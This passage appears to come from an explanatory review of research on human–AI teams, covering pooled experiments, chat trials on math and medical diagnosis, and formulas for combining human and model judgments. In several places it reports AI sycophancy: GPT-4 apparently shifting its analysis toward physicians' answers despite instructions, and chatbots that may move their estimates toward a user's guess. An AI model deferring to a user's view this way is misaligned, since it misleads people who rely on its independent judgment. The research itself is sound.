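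| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| I² | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Pair against better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 171 |
| I² | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The typical result with conversational systems is also augmentation without strong synergy. Neither review reports how sycophantic the systems were, so the figures can't show how much of the loss comes from assistants that agree too readily.

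How much pairs improved on people alone again depended on which member was stronger. The improvement was large when the model was stronger, but not when the person was (p = 0.007). This weakens the more hopeful part of the 2024 result, because when the person is the better member, the pair shows strong synergy only if the person does better with the model's help than alone.

Pairs also did better against their better member when the person and the model handled different parts of the task, the only feature for which Vaccaro's team reports a link with this comparison (p = 0.031). In 2024 the team had only four such results, from three experiments, with an average g of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one experiment, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI used to assess patients. The therapists alone were 75 percent accurate, the AI alone 87 percent and the combination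 93 percent.

Gains over the person alone were larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), although the 2024 review had found no difference. Part of this effect may come from explanations simply persuading people to agree more with the AI, which raised accuracy in the used-car experiment because the AI was usually right. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001).

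These correlations come from experiments that also differ in many other ways. For example, experiments that divided the work may also have used tasks that are easy to divide. Vaccaro's team tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. They describe the analysis as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

### How far the averages can be trusted

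*AutoAnalysis* compares pairs with their better member in 54 of its 451 experiments, because the others did not test the model alone. Those 54 may favor tasks that models do well by themselves, since it is much easier to run a model on a set of multiple-choice questions than to have it complete a semester of coursework. Researchers may also be more likely to test a model alone when they suspect it will beat the pair. Either effect would make the average loss in these experiments larger than the average across all 451. Both reviews also choose the better member after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison slightly against the pair.

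The estimated gains over people alone may also be too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies changed nothing in *AutoAnalysis*, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't settle whether the gains are inflated.

The AI agents may have misread or missed papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they regard as a sanity check rather than a proper test of reliability. A second agent, based on Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked. But finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10 percent of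 papers, and two language models can make the same mistake.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They checked all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. The restaurant owner, by contrast, finds out every Sunday how accurate her estimate and the chatbot's were.

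Only 10 of the 74 studies told people the right answers as they went along. Their average g against the better member was 0.12, compared with −0.17 for results without feedback. When the AI also explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

The positive averages are less certain than the negative average for explanations without feedback. The 0.30 average comes from 24 effect sizes and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback alone, and more than a third of the results with feedback come from the Bansal experiment on reviews and LSAT questions, where people and the AI were fairly evenly matched. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger's team accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. In three studies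 with data on every answer, people learned to follow a better AI over time if they had useful signals. The objection is a good reason to run experiments that vary feedback, but it doesn't overturn the average.

Another limitation is that the model tested in a paper is usually out of date by the time the paper passes peer review. A better model would probably help people more and be harder for a pair to beat, so the averages may understate both the pair's gain over people alone and its loss against the model alone.

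Some fields have few studies to pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, only two of which compared clinicians' accuracy with and without a language model. In the pooled estimate, clinicians were right 1.59 times as often with a model (interval 0.08 to 32.74). In studies that also tested the model alone, the pairs did not consistently beat it.

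### Why the losses may not be growing

The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't establish that pairs are falling further behind as AI improves. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and the difference could easily be chance. When Vaccaro's team left out outlying results, the 2024 figure became −0.25 and the 2026 figure −0.20, which reverses the order.

The reviews also cover different systems, tasks and people. A larger share of experiments with a strong model would make the average more negative even if pairs did as well as before on every task. A more uniform set of participants would also make it more negative, because g divides by the spread of their scores. A pair that is 3 points below the model has a g of −0.3 when that spread is 10 points and −0.6 when it is 5.

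In the 2024 review, pairs did better relative to their better member in more recent experiments. The average g against the better member was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Recchia and colleagues point out that the review found no overall loss or gain in its experiments from the last two years. The rise doesn't prove progress, since researchers may have moved on to tasks where people were stronger. To measure a trend, they would have to give the same tasks to similar people with successive generations of models, and test each model alone as well.

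## Trials in which people converse with a model

Averages over many experiments show that person-AI pairs usually score below a strong model alone, but they don't show where in the conversation the pairs lose the model's correct answers. A few trials kept transcripts of the conversations, and their results differ widely. People did far better on mathematics and physics questions with a chatbot than alone, but people working out what might be wrong with a patient did worse with a chatbot than with a search engine.

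### 396 questions and two chatbots

Chang and colleagues used 228 mathematics questions, from elementary to college level, 84 physics questions and 84 questions about right and wrong. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned 10 cents for every correct answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to retype each question or put it in their own words.

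Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 people, who got 55.5 percent of questions right when working alone. GPT-4o alone got 71 percent right, and Llama alone got 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o added an estimated 24 points to a person's score, and working with Llama added an estimated 16. By these estimates, people working with either chatbot scored higher than the person or the chatbot did alone.

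But the 71 and 39 percent come from a test in which the models had to reply with a single letter and could not work anything out first. Chang and colleagues also let the models reply at length, as they did in the conversations, and their scores rose a great deal. The table gives the percentages of right answers, with pairs in which the person went straight to the chatbot:

| Chatbot and subject | Person alone | Model, one letter | Model, full reply | Pair |
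|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high-school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral questions | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, all 396 questions | 58 | 71 | 87 | 78 |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| Llama, high-school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
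| Llama, college mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral questions | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |
| Llama, all 396 questions | 61 | 39 | 64 | 69 |

People working with GPT-4o scored 20 points higher than people working alone, but 9 points lower than GPT-4o alone when it could write a full reply. This is augmentation without strong synergy, the usual result in the pooled reviews. The pairs beat GPT-4o only if we compare them with its score when it was limited to one-letter answers, a handicap it doesn't have in an ordinary conversation.

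The results for Llama are better evidence of strong synergy. People working with Llama scored 69 percent, or 73 percent when they had first answered the question themselves, compared with 64 percent for Llama alone and 61 percent for people alone. Much of the advantage came from people and Llama being good at different subjects. Someone who used Llama's answers in mathematics and physics and their own on moral questions would have scored about 70 percent. Within a single subject, the pairs never reliably beat whichever of the two scored higher alone.

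### One ability alone, another with AI

Riedl and Weidmann based their estimates on a statistical model that separates skilled people from easy questions. It works in three steps:

1. Every person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI.
2. Every question has one difficulty for people alone and another for people with AI.
3. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the person's ability exceeds the question's difficulty:

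chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For example, a person whose solo ability is 0.2 above a question's solo difficulty has a 55 percent chance of answering it correctly alone. If their ability with AI is 1.2 above the question's difficulty with AI, their chance with AI is 77 percent. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit about 11,000 answers. Many people gave only three solo answers, so it pulls each person's estimate towards the average. It describes the whole group much better than it describes any one person.

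A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted unseen answers better than one with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, which suggests that solo ability is a poor predictor of ability with AI. But the correlation was 0.64 among people who gave six solo answers, which measure solo ability more precisely. The two abilities seem to differ, though it is unclear by how much.

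People with low solo ability gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI narrowed the skill gap by 59 percent, but this is the reduction in variance. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by about 35 percent. Some narrowing is also unavoidable on a test with a maximum score, because someone who gets 90 percent right alone can gain at most 10 percentage points.

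The statistical model can also simulate how the same person would answer the same question alone and with AI. In these simulations, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29 percent of questions with GPT-4o and 25 percent with Llama. They switched from right to wrong on 8.6 percent with GPT-4o and 12.3 percent with Llama, so they lost about 15 percent and about 21 percent, respectively, of the answers they would have got right alone.

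About half of the participants in Chang and colleagues' study answered each question themselves before opening the chat, so the researchers could count switches directly. These participants corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Both rates are lower than in the simulations. The simulations may overstate switching if they don't account for people who have worked out an answer and are sure of it. People may also be more reluctant to change an answer once they have written it down.

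### Attention to what the chatbot knows

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for habits associated with working well with AI. They used a language model to rate each person's messages, from 0 to 5, on how much attention the person paid to the information the chatbot had or needed. Psychologists call the capacity to reason about another mind "theory of mind". A user might show it by mentioning that they are a beginner in physics, or by pointing out that the chatbot has misunderstood the question.

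People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings were not reliably linked to how well they did alone. The chatbot's replies also tended to be better on questions where a person's rating was higher than usual for them. This makes it less likely that the ratings only reflect experience with chatbots.

Ratings of how much users attend to what information the chatbot has correlate modestly (0.22) with the part of their skill with AI that their solo ability does not predict. Saying hello or asking for a justification also raises the ratings, and a user who asks a chatbot to justify its answer may get a better reply without having thought about what information it has. An experiment would have to train some users to think about this to show that doing so improves their results.

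### Did people simply copy the chatbot?

People can score higher with a chatbot than alone without any real collaboration, by copying its correct answers. A pilot for the ChatBench study suggests that copying accounts for most of the improvement. In 63 of 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, the chatbot had given the new answer.

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the model, because they also improved on questions it could not solve alone. AI would raise a person's chance of a right answer from 50 percent to 69 percent on these questions, and to 80 percent on questions the model could solve. But this test relies on the one-letter scores. GPT-4o got 49 percent of the high-school mathematics questions right with a single letter and 85 percent with a full reply. It could therefore answer many of the questions it supposedly couldn't solve when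 it was in conversation, where people could copy it.

A later test in the same paper avoids this problem by using the full replies. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, pairs scored 4.6 points higher (95 percent interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever member was more likely to be right. This is better evidence that conversation can produce something new, but the effect is much smaller than the overall gain of 16 to 24 points.

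People also chose between answers with some skill. In 1,395 cases, only one of the two answers, the person's first or the model's, was right. In these cases, the share of their own right answers that people kept and the share of the model's right answers that they adopted add up to 147 percent. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would average 100 percent. The gap between d1 and d0 is therefore about 47 points, close to the 50 in the 100-question example. This figure is approximate because the test also uses the one-letter scores.

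Another possible explanation is that users got several tries. GPT-4o and Llama ran with some randomness, so they could answer the same question differently each time. Several tries help a model as several members help a group solve a puzzle, because only one has to succeed. A user who asks again and recognises the right answer can do much better than the model does with a single reply. Taking the most common of several answers would not help if the model kept giving the same wrong one. The solo scores are averages over 50 tries per question, so they don't show how well the model could do by choosing among its answers.

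This also makes it harder to tell how much users' own prompts helped. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a right answer to a question GPT-4o almost always got wrong alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 49 percent of them, which the researchers attribute to the user's prompting. But because they counted only these conversations, the share could be that high even if prompting made no difference. For example, if GPT-4o happens to be right in 8 of 100 conversations and the user finds the answer without its help in another 8, GPT-4o will have supplied half of the right answers.

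The order of the tasks is a less likely explanation. Everyone worked alone before working with AI, so they might have improved through practice. But when some participants answered a second set of questions alone, they did slightly worse than on the first, probably because they were tired. A second look at the same question doesn't explain the gain with GPT-4o either, because pairs scored 78 percent whether or not the person had already answered the question.

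### Advice without a conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the Bansal experiment, whose pairs beat both members on average but missed most of the available gain. The next table shows how many points people gained or lost by seeing the AI's fixed answer:

| Task | AI accuracy | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
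| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| LSAT questions | 65% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with AI did worse than people alone on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong. They did better overall because the AI was usually right. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right on fewer than about 63 percent of the book reviews, they would have done better without it.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, participants also differed almost as much in how readily they followed the AI as in overall skill. Someone who follows advice readily will look like a skilled user when the AI is usually right and a poor one when it is often wrong, so a single accuracy score isn't enough to tell good judgment from deference.

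Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation helps even when the AI is wrong, while one-way advice does not, but the comparison uses "wrong" in two senses. In the Bansal experiment, it means that the person saw a wrong answer. In the conversations, it means that the model usually failed a one-letter test, though it may well have given the user the right answer. A fair comparison would use only conversations in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Llama's results on moral questions suggest that conversation doesn't always protect people from a model's errors. Llama was right on only about half of these questions, and people scored 72 percent with it and 79 percent alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

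### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK a harder task. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

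Some participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it replies. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage, in percent:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
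|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Chatbot's messages to the user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User's final answer | under 35 | under 35 | under 35 |

On average, the rate of naming a relevant condition was about 26 points lower in the conversations than in the model's solo answers, and at least 34 points lower again in the users' final answers. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot. Pairs therefore did worse than both the model alone and people without it.

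Part of the loss came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In the headache scenario, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

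The models also made mistakes. Some gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and one gave a British user the Australian emergency number. Users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say. Sycophancy could make such questions more harmful, but the trial did not measure it.

The largest loss came after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of them were relevant. Users named an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 39 percent of those were relevant. Users therefore picked relevant conditions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

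The scoring exaggerates the size of this loss. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a long list was more likely to count as right than a short one. Comparing choices of what to do is fairer because everyone had to pick one option. The models alone chose correctly 56 percent of the time on average, compared with about 43 percent for people with a chatbot, who did about as well as the control group.

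Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 percent of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57 percent. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss much of the trouble real people have using it.

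### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians gained little from GPT-4 in an early trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, even though they should be better than the public at deciding which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources.

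The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 percent interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent when a researcher gave it each full case with a carefully developed prompt.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts may have been worse than the researchers'. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since most points were for listing diagnoses, evidence and next steps. A model can write these in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on a typical case.

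The result doesn't apply to all medical reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, tested 92 physicians on questions about how to manage a patient's care, none of which had a single right answer. Physicians who could use GPT-4 did better than those with only conventional resources.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the diagnostic cases again with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, keeping the same kind of answer sheet and the same scoring system as the earlier trial. This time, a researcher showed the physicians how to paste the whole case into the chat. Some physicians consulted the AI from the start. Others first wrote their own answers and pasted them in with the case, and the AI then gave its opinion and summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

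Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The AI alone scored 87 percent according to the paper's results section and 90 percent according to its abstract. Neither AI-assisted group's score differed reliably from the AI's, so the trial shows augmentation but not strong synergy.

The 10-point gain with the AI first comes from comparing different physicians. The 7-point gain with the AI second comes from comparing the same physicians before and after they saw its opinion, so it may include some benefit from a second look at the case. These physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

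Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, although the two groups' total scores did not differ reliably. The 9-point difference may have arisen because the AI was less independent when it went second. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its analysis. This may be sycophancy, or the AI may simply have given weight to an expert's opinion.

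### Why some pairs gained and others did not

The next table gives the scores from these trials in percent. "Without the model" includes reference books and search engines in the medical trials:

| Trial | Without the model | Model alone | Average member | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 58 | 87 | 73 | 78 |
| Chang and colleagues, Llama | 61 | 64 | 62 | 69 |
| Bean and colleagues, course of action | about 43 | 56 | about 50 | about 43 |
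| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 92 | 83 | 76 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 87 | 81 | 85 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75 | 87 | 81 | 82 |

The results differ partly because people had different resources without the model. Participants in the ChatBench study had no outside help when they worked alone, so a chatbot could help them a great deal. The medical control groups could look things up, so a chatbot had to improve on that. But this can't explain why so many of the model's right answers were missing from people's final answers.

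How the problem reached the model seems to matter more. A mathematics question is short, and most of its content is needed to solve it. The medical scenarios for the public included details of the patient's life unrelated to the illness, and users had to decide what to pass on. In the later physician trial, pasting in the whole case removed this difficulty, and the pairs came much closer to the model's score. The two physician trials were also a year apart and used different instructions for the AI, so pasting may not fully explain the smaller gap.

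Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent, and a wrong answer in 21 percent. Although the questions were short, the user's first real message in most conversations did not closely restate the question, and it often left out something essential. Most of these failures occurred before the user had a right answer to accept or reject, whereas the public's failures in the medical trial more often occurred after the model had given one.

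One likely reason for this difference is that mathematics answers are easier to prove correct, and with four options people can easily tell which one the chatbot recommends. A patient who hears about two or three possible illnesses has little basis for choosing between them. The ChatBench results fit this explanation. With GPT-4o, people gained 29 points in both high-school mathematics and physics but only 6 points on moral questions, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The study's large average gain may therefore be a poor guide to judgment tasks.

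All of these trials used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information or giving a clear recommendation, which could reduce both kinds of loss. But pairs may fall further behind stronger models, as in the earlier arithmetic. GPT-4o, when it could reply in full, scored 23 points higher than Llama on the 396 questions, but people paired with GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people paired with Llama.

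## Procedures for combining the two judgments

In most experiments so far, a person saw the model's answer and then decided what to do with it. People combined the two judgments in their heads and lost many right answers in the process. Researchers have tried other methods, such as having the person and the model answer separately and combining their answers with a formula.

### Helping people to answer

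Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions, most of them about the behaviour of AI systems. People judged, for instance, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgments. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted, so the human judgment came from a committee rather than one person. On questions about other cultures, committees without help scored 71 percent, compared with 60 percent for individuals.

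Across all the questions, committees without help scored 62.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3 percent. The selection ceiling was 78.0 percent, so choosing well between their answers could have added up to 12.7 points to Sonnet's score. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of another model, Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). A committee was therefore a more useful partner for either model than the other model was.

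For the first kind of help, Sonnet wrote up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. People saw the answers in random order and didn't know which one the model preferred, which was meant to help them notice when that one was wrong. For the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was fairly sure of and left the rest to the person. This divides the work, which the pooled experiments had linked to better results.

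The table shows the percentage of questions that committees got right. Some figures follow from others in the paper:

| Help | All questions | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5 | 76 | 37 |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7 | 84 | 21 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5 | 78 | 36 |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5 | 89 | 22 |

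The committees' overall scores hardly changed, but their answers became much more like the model's. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions. With Sonnet's candidates, that share fell to about 7 percent. This lowered the ceiling, the score that a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would reach, from 78 percent to about 72.

Neither kind of help worked as intended. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than picking at random. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so perhaps its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly checked its work.

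These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and there is no record that they assigned people at random. Less able participants could explain a lower score, but they would probably have done worse on every kind of question, whereas people with help did better where the model was right. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could also search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people, so their help was worse than their solo scores suggest. On one of these sets, Sonnet's candidates lowered committees' accuracy by 26 points.

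### Choosing between finished answers

If people keep their own answers, a rule can choose between those and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried three rules. The first chose the answer with the higher confidence. A committee's confidence was measured by how far its members agreed. The second chose the committee's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to estimate each side's chance of being right, and chose the answer more likely to be right.

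The researchers tested these rules in 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined judgments scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. That average gives a set of 58 questions the same weight as a set of more than a thousand. If we pool all the test questions, the best rule for combining Sonnet's judgments with those of committees without help beat Sonnet alone by about 0.9 points, out of a possible gain of about 12.

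The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure was 68 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for agreement within a committee. Models also sometimes repeated the same wrong answer every time. Sonnet did this in all five runs on 39 unsafe household tasks, so the first rule kept its answer although the committee was right. One rule for Gemini always chose the model's answer and so missed all 418 of the committees' corrections.

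Someone choosing between Sonnet's answer and the committee's could do much better by counting the statements Sonnet marked true than by following a rule based on confidence. Each cultural question had several statements to mark true or false, and usually just one was true. Among questions that only one side got right overall, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet marked more than one statement true. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and the committee 20 times.

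However, the researchers found this pattern by going through the answers afterwards, and such patterns may not hold for other tasks. They gave a language model instructions, drawn from an earlier study, about which questions suit people and which suit AI. Its choices scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues' theorem also suggests that a rule has to come from records of how the particular judges have done on the same kind of case.

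### Combining the answers with a formula

A formula can combine both answers instead of discarding one. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Image classifiers, now old, gave a probability for every category. The researchers used photographs with known answers to estimate how well each side's confidence matched its accuracy and how closely the two sides' judgments were correlated. They could then use both judgments of a new photograph to calculate its most probable category.

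Taking confidence into account made the combined judgment considerably more accurate. On the most distorted photographs, a formula that used only the two answers was right 63.6 percent of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6 percent, adding the classifier's confidence instead raised it to 70.7 percent, and adding both raised it to 72.2 percent.

Steyvers and colleagues compared these mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of classifiers, which is usually a harder test than comparing them with a single person or a single classifier. The mixed pairs were often more accurate, because a person's judgments correlated at only about 0.4 with a classifier's, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. But they were more accurate only when the person and the classifier had fairly similar accuracy.

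Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler method that also works for language models. For a question with two options, it amounts to a weighted vote:

score = (person's weight × confidence × vote) + (model's weight × confidence × vote)

A vote is +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and the weights come from past questions with known answers. The chance that the first option is right is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

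Suppose a doctor is 0.9 confident that a bone is broken, a model is 0.5 confident that it isn't, and their weights are 2 and 3. The score is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, which gives a 57 percent chance of a break, so the pair adopts the doctor's answer even though the model has the larger weight. Without confidence, the score would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the pair would adopt the model's answer in every disagreement. A pair that votes this way on yes-or-no questions therefore can't be more accurate than its better member unless it uses confidence.

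Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each made up of a real abstract and a version whose results GPT-4 had changed. They combined the choices of 171 neuroscientists with those of three Llama 2 models, which did better than the neuroscientists on average. Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models, but it no longer helped reliably when the formula ignored confidence. On the distorted photographs, though, this formula did as well without confidence as with it, so the value of confidence depends on the task and the formula.

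They chose the Llama models partly because better ones were available, and a person can add little to a far superior partner. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting contest about new business ventures that included a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining this model, the best in the contest, with the best human forecaster gave less accurate forecasts than the model alone. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers identified it as the best of 20 after seeing the results and tried only simple ways of combining forecasts. But Shi and colleagues' rules, some of which also fitted weights to confidence, gained little with fairly recent models. The successes with photographs and abstracts may not carry over to today's systems.

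### Panels of physicians and models

Answers to open questions are harder to combine because there may be thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on an online training platform. Each response could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses per case.

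The researchers first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then got 1 point for being ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the physician or model that had named it. The weights reflected accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

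In this made-up example, the physicians have a weight of 1 and the model has a weight of 1.2:

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1st (1.0) | – | – | 1.0 |
| Pericarditis | – | 1st (1.0) | – | 1.0 |
| Heart failure | – | – | 1st (1.2) | 1.2 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2nd (0.5) | 2nd (0.5) | 2nd (0.6) | 1.6 |

The panel's combined diagnosis is the clot, although no member ranked it first. If that diagnosis is right, the panel is correct on a case where all three members' first choices were wrong. A panel can therefore exceed the selection ceiling for first choices without any discussion.

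Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The best model improved the least. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, usually in first place. When physicians and models were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, so the right one tended to collect more points.

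Zöller and colleagues warn that the gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded many of the simple cases common in everyday practice. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody treated a patient on the panel's advice. If a physician has the final say over the panel's diagnosis, that physician must again decide when to accept advice. The researchers suggest asking another physician only when the first one disagrees with the models or is unsure, which would cost less than a full panel.

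### Keeping the user's view from the model

These formulas work best when neither the person nor the AI has influenced the other's answer. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of the person's judgment. Their classifiers received only the photograph, but a chatbot usually receives whatever its user has typed, including any opinion the user has given.

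A sycophantic assistant cannot shift its estimate towards the user's if it never sees the user's estimate, however strongly it has been trained to agree. On the third Saturday, the restaurant owner expected 130 guests. If the chatbot had seen that guess and moved halfway towards it, the average of their two estimates would have been wrong by 18.75 guests. Hiding the guess from the chatbot reduces that error to 7.5.

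To use this method, she could write down her own estimate, then open a new chat and ask for a number without hinting at hers. She should still give the chatbot the relevant facts, such as the weather, the bookings and the coach party that cancelled. She also has to avoid revealing her guess indirectly, for example by asking for a fish order for 130 guests. The chatbot's stored notes about her might also contain her guess.

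Leaving out the user's view seems more reliable than telling the model to form its own view first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians' answers seem to have influenced GPT-4 despite such an instruction. But leaving out the user's view protects only the first answer. The chatbot may later raise its estimate just because the owner says it sounds low, so she should note its first number before the discussion starts. She can then check whether a later change came with a new fact or a better argument. Independence also can't remove mistakes that both would make separately, such as overlooking a street festival. None of these studies compared pairs whose model had seen the user's view with pairs whose model had not, so it is unclear how much accuracy real users would gain.

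### Learning from results

A person who keeps the final say can get better at combining their own answers with the AI's by learning which were right. In their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues linked this feedback to better results, especially when the AI explained its answers. The evidence for feedback in general is weak, since the data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. The ratio was 21 among experiments with explanations, but feedback made no clear difference in experiments without them.

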